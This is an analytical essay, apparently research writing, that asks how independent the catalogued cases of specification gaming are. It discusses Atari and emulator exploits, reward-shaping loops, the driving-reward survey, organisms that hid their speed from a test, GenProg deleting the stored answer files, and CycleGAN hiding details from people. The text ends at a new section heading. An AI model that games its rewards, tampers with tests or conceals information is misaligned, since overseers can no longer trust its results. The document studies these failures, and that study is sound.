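Correlations between scores can also fail to reveal common loopholes. If every algorithm exploited a bug that multiplied its score by ten, all the log scores would rise by about the same amount, and the correlations would barely change. The set of five also predicts scores poorly on games that are hard to explore. Two of those games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, account for four of the eleven Atari entries.

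Correlated scores might lead to correlated gaming if stronger optimizers find more loopholes in every game. But that link would come from the general tendency itself, so it isn't a reason to discount the cases. To measure whether the loopholes themselves are related, researchers would need a record of which algorithms gamed which games.

The benchmark results come from fewer organizations than the exploits do. Of 17 algorithms listed with results on all 57 games, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind. Cost is one reason. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that reproducing the results of Rainbow, a well-known algorithm, would take $11,000 to $36,000 of computing. But a researcher needs only one game to find an exploit. The master list's Atari entries come from eight papers or posts, including work from the University of Freiburg and the car-parts company Valeo as well as OpenAI and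 DeepMind.

All eleven entries date from 2017 to 2019, but researchers were still using *Montezuma's Revenge* in March 2026, when *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* reported the platform bug. They had studied the game for years without discovering this exploit. A single paper doesn't show how widely researchers still use the ALE.

### Nintendo and Sega games

Three of the four remaining emulator entries come from PlayFun, a program that Tom Murphy wrote to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. It paused *Tetris* indefinitely to avoid losing. In *Bubble Bobble* it died deliberately because the game then moved its character to the restart point. When it was about to lose an ice hockey match, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw.

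These entries share an author and a program, so together they count as little more than one case against the suggestion that PlayFun was an odd design. But only the hockey exploit needed a bug. Pausing and dying are normal parts of the other two games, so no single fix would have prevented all three exploits.

The fourth entry comes from a 2018 OpenAI contest that used games from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* series. A reinforcement learning agent slipped through the walls of a level, which let it move further right and score more. The entry shares no software or authors with PlayFun, but the agent exploited a bug in the game world much as the hockey player did.

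Several of these agents also died to gain an advantage. The *Qbert* agent died to kill an enemy, the *Road Runner* agent to avoid the next level, and PlayFun to change position. *First return, then explore* reports a fourth example, which is not on the master list. Its agent sacrificed lives in *Montezuma's Revenge* to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life carried no penalty. These cases come from four games, two consoles and several kinds of optimizer, so grouping them by emulator would hide that each agent gained more by dying than it lost.

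## Do the same habits of reward design cause failures on different platforms?

Designers on separate teams often make the same choices when they turn a goal into a numerical reward. For example, the agents that died to gain an advantage played games with no code in common, but in each game the penalty for dying was too small. Counting simulators or emulators does not reveal this kind of shared source. Four such habits explain cases on platforms as different as a toy robot and a dungeon game.

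### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for staying upright and moving towards the goal, but didn't penalize it for moving away. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent learned to circle the goal in a stable loop.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle starts 50 metres from the goal and receives +1 for every metre it moves closer and 0 for every metre it moves away. Riding straight to the goal earns 50. A loop that takes the agent 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 and can be repeated, so six laps earn 60. A bonus of 1,000 for arriving would only raise the number of laps needed, because a direct ride would then earn 1,050 and 106 laps would earn 1,060. If the agent also lost 1 for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn 10 − 10 = 0.

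The soccer robot on the master list has the same kind of flaw. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible. Apparently, each touch earned a reward and losing contact brought no penalty. The list's source for this case is a 1999 paper on how to avoid such mistakes, so one would expect it to include an example.

In 2004, Peter Vamplew reported a related failure in a robot built from Lego Mindstorms. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and he rewarded it for staying on a track. When the track curved, the robot went back along the straight section by alternating left and right turns. Going backwards earned as much reward as going forwards. Since this appears to have been a physical robot, a faulty simulator can't explain the case.

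### Measuring one convenient point

Designers often judge a whole body by the position of one part. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The staged reward was 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming the arm had to be holding it at that height. During development they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

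In another version, the agent grasped the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward. Both are failures of the same staged reward, but the master list includes only the flipped brick.

Krcah's jumping creatures are an evolutionary example, in which he twice measured jumping by the height of a single convenient point. He first used the centre of gravity, which favoured motionless towers. He then switched to the block that was originally closest to the ground, and the creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which swung that block high into the air without a jump.

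The Lego arm and the jumping creatures involved different teams, simulators and kinds of optimizer. They count as two cases for judging whether a particular team, simulator or optimizer was at fault, but as close to one case for judging whether measuring a single point invites this trick.

### Rewarding events that can happen again

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover earned a reward whenever an enemy lost hit points or shield points. Suppose a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Destroying it outright earns 150, but draining its shields and letting them recover earns 50 each time, for a total of 200 after four rounds.

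The dungeon game *NetHack* has a similar problem. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's score as the reward, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending.

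Several teams may have found this strategy independently, which would make it better evidence about frequency than a single anecdote. But the agents all played the same game for the same score, so the repeated finding does little to rule out that this particular score was at fault. The boat race, the *Qbert* cliff and the pinball agent show the same habit in other games.

### Rewarding novelty

Some designers encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. Peter Whidden tried this with the game *Pokémon Red*. His program stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent left its starting room as he had hoped, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where random combinations of animated water, animated flowers and walking people kept producing new screens.

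Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap arose only when a reward for novelty was combined with random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels.

A second case is the language model that wrote programming puzzles with false comments. The comments made similar puzzles appear to require different skills. In both cases the designers measured superficial variety when they wanted meaningful variety.

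### How to give hints without creating loops

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping reward that makes loops like the bicycle's worthless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the following amount on top of the true reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

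Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, rewards count equally whenever they arrive. An agent that passes through states A, B and C and returns to A then receives:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards around a loop of any length add up to zero. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. It would rise from −50 to −40 on the way in, which adds 10 to the reward, and fall back to −50 on the way out, which subtracts 10.

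With γ below 1, the shaping rewards over T steps have a discounted total of:

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

In a long trial the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 50 metres from the goal receives 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A bicycle that rides to the goal receives the same total, so the reward for standing still does not create a new loophole. If trials end after a fixed time, the designer can keep the totals equal by setting the final potential to zero.

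Because the shaping rewards add the same total to every course of action, they can't change which one is best. Researchers call this guarantee policy invariance. It would have helped in only some of the cases above.

| Case | What earned the reward | Effect of using a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Moving closer to the goal | A loop earns nothing |
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Losing contact cancels the last touch |
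| StarCraft | Damage to enemies | Recovery cancels the last damage |
| Lego arm | Height of one point | Flipping the brick can't beat stacking it |
| Jumping creatures | Height of one block | None, because height was the whole objective |
| *NetHack* | Game score | None while the score is the objective |
| *Pokémon Red* | Unfamiliar screens | A fixed potential can't express novelty, which depends on what the agent has already seen |

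Adding a potential-based shaping reward gives an agent hints without changing which behaviour is optimal. If the original reward is wrong, shaping therefore preserves the error. The guarantee also doesn't cover the learning process, so an agent with a badly chosen potential may still learn slowly or get stuck before it reaches the optimal behaviour.

### How researchers design rewards in practice

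A survey of research on autonomous driving suggests that these habits extend beyond a few careless projects. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to control cars. They were confident that 13 included shaping rewards, and thought that another two arguably did. Designers had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These rewards rely on guesses about how to drive well instead of measuring whether the journey was good, and the guesses can be wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

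Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping rewards. None of those eight described which part of its reward was the true objective and which was shaping, and none discussed policy invariance or any similar guarantee, although the policy invariance theorem had appeared about two decades earlier.

For nine of the ten papers, the team could compare the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving halfway to the destination and crashing. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. For example, a car that earns 1 per metre and loses 100 for a collision gets 500 − 100 = 400 by crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip, but 0 by staying parked.

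Even the other two reward functions permitted a great deal of risk. Under the strictest of the nine, a car scored higher by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine papers involved a racing game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard.

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. The teams wrote a weighted sum of several quantities, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the sum until they were satisfied. The sample is small and comes from one field, but Knox and colleagues suspect from conversations with other researchers that the practice is widespread.

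Despite these flaws, the survey found no blatant loophole in the published driving agents. The nearest case was a car that kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the best racing line. So a flawed reward doesn't always lead to dramatic gaming. Knox and colleagues also suggest that designers working by trial and error would have noticed a catastrophic loophole and changed the reward before publishing. If so, gaming is more common during development than in published agents.

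Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues identified two dangers of this way of working in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The designer may overfit the reward to the algorithm they happened to use, so that it doesn't suit others. The reward may also specify the wrong task, because designers tend to judge each step separately while the algorithm maximizes the total. The bicycle's reward is an example of the second danger. Giving +1 for approaching the goal and 0 for retreating looks reasonable one step at a time, and the mistake shows only in the total for a whole lap, which is positive even though the bicycle ends where it started.

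A related habit is testing a reward only in familiar situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers choose a reward that works in the training scenarios they picture, but agents later encounter new ones. They propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as the goal itself.

Researchers are still developing tools to catch such errors. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour with those that a reward function implies. This check could reveal that a reward function ranks crashing above staying parked. But the paper warns that inaccurately reported preferences could mislead the designer.

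### Does recurrence across optimizers show generality?

Dharna and colleagues offer a different interpretation of similar cases. They point to two pairs of similar exploits, each pair found by different optimization methods, and conclude that reward hacking is not specific to one algorithm.

In one pair of cases, the bodies fall over. Sims's evolved creatures grew tall and toppled. David Ha's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), let reinforcement learning agents change their own bodies while they learned to move. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that one agent grew extremely long legs so that it could reach the goal by falling forward.

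The two cases are 24 years apart and come from different researchers, programs and kinds of optimizer, so they are good evidence that this behaviour isn't limited to evolutionary algorithms. But both projects rewarded movement over a limited distance or time and let the optimizer choose the shape of the body. When a uniform tower topples, its centre of mass moves sideways by about half its height. Under Sims's measure, average speed over ten seconds, a 10-metre tower would score about 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre tower about 1, provided that each finished falling in time. Any optimizer that could adjust height could therefore raise the score by making the body taller, without learning to coordinate any limbs.

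Although long legs let the agent in the falling case avoid walking, letting an agent redesign its body isn't a flaw in itself. In another of Ha's tasks, a four-legged agent grew longer, thinner legs that made it a better walker and raised its average score from 3,447 to 5,789.

Suppose a reader considers three explanations of the falling bodies equally likely: a general tendency to find loopholes, a habit of reward design that makes this loophole unusually easy to find, and a peculiarity of evolutionary algorithms. Suppose too that an agent trained with reinforcement learning would fall over in this way with probability 0.8 under either of the first two explanations, but only 0.1 under the third. Ha's case then lowers the probability of a peculiarity of evolutionary algorithms from 33 to 6 percent. It raises the other two explanations to 47 percent each, so it does not help the reader choose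 between them.

The other pair, the elbow-walking robot and the hip-sliding humanoid, is weaker evidence. The robot's gait came from the evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites, while Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained the humanoid partly with reinforcement learning. But both searches covered every combination of foot contact times, including zero for every foot.

If a designer divides each foot's contact time into five levels, a six-legged robot has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and in one of them no foot touches the ground. The search is supposed to find a gait for that combination if it can. Batra's team had thought such a gait impossible, but they had dropped the rule about falls to see what behaviour would appear. Together, the two cases show that two optimizers can find a solution people had ruled out. They provide less evidence about whether optimizers depart from what their designers asked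 for, because both teams had asked for gaits with as little foot contact as possible.

A list of 62 entries also contains 1,891 possible pairs, so a few strikingly similar exploits are unsurprising. Two matching pairs would be more convincing if someone had predicted them, for instance by naming a reward and an optimizer that would later game it.

Failures that occur without the suspected habit of reward design are better evidence for a general tendency than more failures that occur with it. In StarCraft, agents rewarded for damage exploited the shields. Other StarCraft agents exploited a gap in the training software by handing their units over to the built-in player. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that these agents were training without shaping rewards, so a shaping reward can't explain their exploit. The hide-and-seek agents also had a simple reward and still exploited the physics.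 Habits of reward design therefore explain many of the failures in scoring, but not the tendency to exploit flaws elsewhere in the environment.

### Would the same habits persist in new systems?

Someone who uses the catalogues as a warning can reply that a shared habit hardly weakens the warning. Fixing a simulator once protects everyone who installs the new version, but each new task needs its own reward, so designers can repeat an old mistake indefinitely. If these habits are hard to avoid, future systems will fail in the same ways, whether or not optimizers generally tend to find loopholes.

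The Lego experiments show why designers are tempted to use shaping. The arm never learned the full task when it was rewarded only for stacking. Adding a reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It did so only when the designers also added rewards that varied smoothly with distance. Each added component gave them another chance to make a mistake. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

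But Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping. They started each trial at a random point along the path a trained controller had taken to complete the task. With the plain reward for stacking, every agent then learned a reliable strategy within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. However, this method needs a controller or a person who can already perform the task. When the team used only two kinds of starting position, with the brick on the table or already in the gripper, the arm still learned nothing from the plain reward.

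Designers can avoid each of these four habits, though sometimes with drawbacks. They can penalize retreat, measure the whole body, subtract recovered damage or raise a threshold for novelty. Avoiding proxies altogether is much harder, and a new proxy may have a flaw that none of these habits explains.

The reply therefore supports the practical forecast that agents will keep gaming rewards that people write in the usual way. That forecast assumes the habit will continue, so cases that share it are relevant evidence. The reply fails for the broader claim that optimizers would game almost any objective, because the habit could still explain the failures, and another circling agent would do little to rule that out.

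Language models may also write more of the rewards in future. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several methods in which language models write or revise reward functions, including one that uses human feedback to guide the revisions. If many teams rely on the same few models for this, their rewards could share more mistakes than rewards written by separate groups of people, and new cases of gaming would overlap more than the old ones do.

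## How many independent cases remain after allowing for overlap?

The effective number of independent cases depends on which common cause a reader suspects. The table groups the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the April 2024 copy of the master list, in six ways and gives the inverse Simpson number for each.

| Entries grouped by | Largest groups | Effective number | Suspected common cause |
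|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Two groups of 3 | 44.7 | One mistaken or unusual report |
| Project | 5, 3 and 3 | 38.4 | One careless team |
| Platform, where named | Atari 11 | 20.2 | One faulty program |
| Platform, at worst | MuJoCo 12, Atari 11 | 12.0 | One faulty program |
| Kind of environment | Simulated physics 27, emulated consoles 15 | 3.6 | Something peculiar to simulations or to video games |
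| Failure class | Incomplete scores 24, bugs 17 | 3.8 | One kind of flaw |

The live spreadsheet may have changed since this copy was made, so the figures apply only to the copy.

### Sources and projects

The 62 entries cite 52 original sources. Two papers, one by Sims and one by Ibarz and colleagues, supply three entries each. Another six sources supply two each, and the remaining 44 supply one each. The squares of these counts add up to 2 × 9 + 6 × 4 + 44 = 86, so the effective number of sources is 62² / 86, or about 44.7.

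Entries that share a citation don't always come from the same project. Two entries cite the catalogue by Lehman and colleagues as their original source but are otherwise unrelated. One is the carbon model. The other comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. An evolved player won many games by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

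PlayFun has the opposite problem, because its three entries cite two sources, a paper and a video. The five entries on learning from human comparisons cite two papers that share three authors. If we separate the first pair and count PlayFun and the human comparisons as one project each, the effective number is 38.4.

Even this figure isn't far below the fifty loopholes Krakovna mentions in arguing that designers can't just repair objectives one flaw at a time. A few careless teams therefore can't account for most of the list. Some people do appear repeatedly, though. Jeff Clune, who helped compile two of the catalogues, co-wrote the papers behind at least three entries: the soft robots, the treasure room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the neural networks meant to learn which foods were poisonous.

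### Platforms and kinds of environment

Two entries share a platform here if the behaviour occurred in the same program, such as a simulator or emulator. Atari has eleven entries, Sims's simulator and PlayFun's Nintendo emulator have three each, and MuJoCo, GenProg and Eurisko have two each. With each of the other 39 entries counted as a separate platform, the effective number is 20.2.

That figure is on the high side because it counts every unnamed platform as a different one. If all ten entries that might have used MuJoCo did use it, the figure falls to 12.0. Better records of the software could change this count by almost half but would hardly affect the count by source.

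Broader groups give a much lower number, because the suspected cause is now simulation or video games in general rather than a bug in one program. There are 27 entries in simulated physics, 15 on emulated consoles, six in other games, four on real hardware, three in artificial life (simulated worlds where programs or creatures compete to survive) and seven in other software or data, which makes 3.6 effective cases.

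### What went wrong in each case

One can sort the entries into failure classes by what the designer would have had to fix to stop the behaviour. The table gives the rule for each class and shows which class each entry belongs to.

| Failure class | Coding rule | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or game bug (17) | The program malfunctioned or allowed impossible physics | Aircraft landing; ceiling; clapping; twitching; soft robots; Box2D legs; suffocation; Half Cheetah; hide-and-seek; carbon atoms; *Montezuma's Revenge* key and treasure room; hockey player; *Qbert* million; *Sonic*; NERO walls; wall sensor |
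| Incomplete score (24) | The environment worked, but its score or rules rewarded unwanted behaviour | Bicycle; block moving; boat race; *Bubble Bobble*; Eurisko's fleets; falling; pole vaulting; football; Go passing; cannibals; Lego stacking; line-following robot; long legs; ball in leg joint; *Elevator Action*; pancake; pinball; empty sorted list; *Qbert* cliff; *Road Runner*; vacuum cleaner; running gaits; soccer robot; *Tetris* |
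| Fooled judge or learned model (9) | A person or trained network accepted something it should have rejected | CycleGAN; goal classifier; model-based planner; *Hero*; *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Pong* reward models; robot hand; *Doom* fireballs |
| Interference or leaked answers (7) | The system disrupted a test or opponent, altered the record, or used information that gave away the answer | Poisonous foods; Eurisko's authorship; organisms playing dead; deleted target files; crashed strategy game; tic-tac-toe; image labels from storage location |
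| Hardware effects (2) | The result depended on unplanned physical properties of a circuit | Evolved radio; Thompson's circuit |
| Other (3) | No class above fits well | Forced gripper; superweapons; reversed reward |

The squares add up to 1,008, which gives an effective number of 3.8. Almost two-fifths of the list concerns incomplete scores, and about a quarter concerns bugs.

Many of these choices are disputable. Lehman and colleagues classify the carbon atoms case as a badly chosen fitness function, whereas the table treats the physicists' energy model as a faulty simulator. They also describe the *Qbert* cliff as a known bug in which the game fails to count the agent's suicide as a lost life, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who found the exploit, wrote that killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life. If they are right, the problem was the score rather than a bug in the game.

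Eight entries could plausibly move into the incomplete score class: the evolved radio, CycleGAN, the returning key, suffocation, the carbon atoms, hide-and-seek, the reversed reward and Eurisko's authorship. Moving them all lowers the effective number to 3.0. Leaving them in place, but classing the *Qbert* cliff as a bug and the empty sorted list as a fooled judge, raises it to 4.0. Disagreements about which class an entry belongs in therefore change the number little, although finer classes would raise it considerably.

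The low figure counts classes of failure, and failures in the same class can need different repairs, so four repairs would not have prevented all 62 failures. For example, a bicycle and a vacuum cleaner both had incomplete scores, but penalizing the bicycle for moving away from its goal would not fix the vacuum cleaner, which lacked rear bumpers. The number of separate repairs, which is closer to the number of projects, matters for judging whether designers can keep up with loopholes. The number of classes matters for a different claim, that optimizers exploit whatever kind of flaw is available.

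### Removing one shared source at a time

We can test which conclusions depend on a shared source by deleting every entry linked to it and seeing which failure classes remain. This is more direct than calculating an effective number of cases, which doesn't identify those conclusions.

| Entries removed | Left | Bug | Score | Judge | Interference | Hardware | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
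| None | 62 | 17 | 24 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Atari (11) | 51 | 14 | 20 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| MuJoCo, where named (2) | 60 | 15 | 24 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| MuJoCo, at worst (12) | 50 | 13 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind (14) | 48 | 13 | 21 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Credited to Lehman and colleagues (14) | 48 | 11 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All of these, with MuJoCo at worst | 22 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

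Every class still has at least one entry after each removal, even the removal of all four sources at once. The 22 entries left in the last row come from 20 original sources. These entries include the bicycle, the vacuum cleaner, the pancake robot and a copy of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever.

The row for OpenAI and DeepMind is an estimate, because the master list doesn't record authors' employers. It excludes the six entries that link to either company's website, the three from Ibarz and colleagues, and five others whose authors or software came from one of the companies: the Lego arm, the block-moving arm, the wall sensor, the reversed reward and the model-based planner.

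The class of fooled judges depends most on these laboratories. Without their cases, only CycleGAN, the *Doom* agent and the goal classifier remain. Google employed researchers on the first two, so excluding Google as well leaves only the goal classifier, a network that classified a robot's attempt to push an object to its target as a certain success when it had failed. That case comes from Berkeley, although Jan Leike of DeepMind supplied it to the master list.

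The cases of interference with tests depend more on the earlier catalogue. Without the entries credited to Lehman and colleagues, three remain: Eurisko's authorship, a strategy game in which evolved players crashed the program to avoid being eliminated, and the image classifier that used storage locations. The strategy game is documented in a paper, but the sources for the other two are a magazine article and a forum comment. Some of the entries with the fewest ties to well-known research groups are also the hardest to check.

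The credit column also understates the overlap with that catalogue. Lehman and colleagues retell 17 of the 62 cases, including both *Qbert* exploits and Thompson's circuit, which reached the master list through other people. Every class still has at least one entry after all 17 are removed.

The hardware effects class remains after all these removals, but both of its entries come from researchers at the University of Sussex, so removing Sussex's entries would eliminate it.

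### Two evolved circuits

The Sussex researchers evolved circuits on real electronic components instead of in a simulator. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had no clock, and a signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones.

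The search tested populations of 50 circuits for 5,000 generations, and the best circuit eventually did the task perfectly. Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs one at a time to find which cells mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. He suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

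Thompson's circuit is a weak example of specification gaming. He wanted a working tone detector and deliberately let the search use any physical property of the chip. The search produced a working detector that used such properties, and Lehman and colleagues list the circuit among valid solutions. It was fragile, since the best individual's score fell by about 7 percent on another part of the same chip, but another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

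An earlier problem with Thompson's score fits the definition better. The score compared the average output voltage for the two tones. Because of small measurement effects, circuits that just copied their input to their output earned a little credit, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted two constants in the formula so that these circuits would score zero. The master list mentions only the strange working circuit, not this loophole.

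The evolved radio is a clearer case. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that Layzell wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, the usual source of timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded the strength of any output, even noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

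Here a is the output's average strength, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency raises the score of a steady signal. Below 60 Hz only the first term counted, so that the circuit couldn't score by picking up mains hum.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

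A faulty simulator can't explain the radio case. But Layzell added the reward for signal strength to make the task learnable, so it is a shaping reward, like the one in the bicycle case. The radio case therefore isn't evidence against the suggestion that shaping causes these failures, because it shares the suspected cause.

The two circuits also aren't fully independent of each other. Thompson and Layzell co-wrote a paper in 1999, and Bird and Layzell cite Thompson's tone detector as evidence that evolution could find timing mechanisms without conventional parts. If Thompson's circuit isn't gaming and the radio's real fault was in how it was scored, the hardware class has no cases left, though the radio is still a good case from outside simulation.

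### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria's digital organisms are unusual because no designer gave them a score to maximize. They were small programs that copied themselves with random errors, and those that copied faster left more descendants. Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Lehman and colleagues recount that he paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

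Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. In response, the organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication.

A simple model shows why this works. If an organism performs such a task with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and later gains the benefit with probability p. The chance of doing both, p(1 − p), is highest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

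The case shares no simulated body, game score or shaping reward with the entries discussed earlier. The organisms did not need to understand that Ofria was testing them, because the test removed every fast replicator that failed to hide its speed. The case is also only partly comparable to the others, because the organisms evolved around a filter he had placed on them rather than satisfying an objective he had set.

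The entry reached the master list through the catalogue by Lehman and colleagues, which Ofria co-wrote, so the two catalogues provide only one account of what happened.

### GenProg and the deleted answers

GenProg evolves changes to faulty programs until they pass a set of tests. In one experiment, the test compared a program's output with the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted those files and produced no output, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and every other in its population. Most of these candidates therefore scored perfectly only because another had deleted the files.

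This case differs from the empty sorted list, where the test was too weak but its files remained intact. The two entries therefore count as two cases against the suggestion that GenProg's designers overlooked just one mistake. But they still share an optimizer, a source and a route into the master list. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the sorting test, but the account of it also comes through Westley Weimer, who co-created GenProg and co-wrote the Lehman catalogue.

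Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes other loopholes that the master list omits. On the first day of experiments, GenProg fixed a security flaw in a web server by removing the server's ability to receive submitted data, an ability that none of the five tests checked. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing. Other candidate programs slept forever, which avoided limits on processor use.

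These extra cases would add entries without adding platforms or teams. They are more useful as evidence of how often the problem occurs, because one group met it repeatedly in routine work. Weimer advised people who write tests to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass.

Another argument doesn't depend on counting these cases. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, observe that tests specify only part of what a program should do. It is always possible to write a program that passes them but behaves incorrectly elsewhere. This shows that loopholes exist for any partial set of tests, but not that a search will find one before it finds a proper repair.

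A repair that removes a feature isn't always harmful. Le Goues and colleagues tested such repairs on past requests to a web server and found no statistically detectable effect on its replies to PHP requests. Whether a repair counts as gaming can therefore depend on who uses the software and for what.

### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko predates almost every other system on the master list and is neither a reinforcement learning agent nor an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Its fleets of stationary, defenceless ships are therefore evidence against explanations based on modern training methods or popular simulators. But the competition's objective was to win, and Eurisko won twice. Its fleets went against what the people who wrote the rules intended, but not necessarily against what Douglas Lenat, the researcher who entered it, intended.

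The second Eurisko entry describes the program gaining points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. This is closer to tampering with a record than to finding a loophole in a game. Both Eurisko entries rely on the same magazine article, so they shouldn't count as independent reports.

### CycleGAN's hidden signal

During training, two further networks called discriminators push CycleGAN to produce realistic images, and a separate penalty pushes it to make accurate round trips. If F turns a photograph x into a map and G turns a map y into a photograph, the penalty for inaccurate round trips is:

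‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one example, a photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof looked solid grey on the map, but the dots returned in exactly the right places in the reconstructed photograph.

To test whether the map contained a hidden signal, the team added faint noise to it. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression. In another test, they edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made both trees appear in the reconstruction, so the network had learned to encode details in the map in a form people couldn't see.

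Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph they tried, and when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of images. That is better evidence of how often this happens than most catalogue entries contain, although it covers only one method.

The objective was hard to satisfy without hiding information in the map. A map doesn't show roof colours or individual trees, so an ordinary map can't restore those details to the photograph. To achieve both realistic maps and near-perfect round trips, the network had to carry the extra information somewhere. The team proposed adding a separate channel for it so that the network wouldn't need to hide it in the picture.

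CycleGAN is therefore weak evidence that optimization favors loopholes over legitimate solutions. It could not have fully met its objective in the way its designers hoped, unlike the boat-race agent, which could have finished the course.

The CycleGAN case's remaining overlap with the other cases is mostly in who publicized it. The master list credits a TechCrunch article, Gwern Branwen and a third contributor, and Dharna and colleagues include the case in their 2026 catalogue. All these accounts are based on the same experiments. The paper reporting those experiments gives enough detail for others to repeat them, which makes CycleGAN easier to check than Eurisko's fleets or Ofria's organisms.

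## Do controlled experiments and language-model agents supply independent evidence?

A controlled experiment supplies the denominator that catalogues lack, the total number of trials, including the ones in which no gaming occurred.

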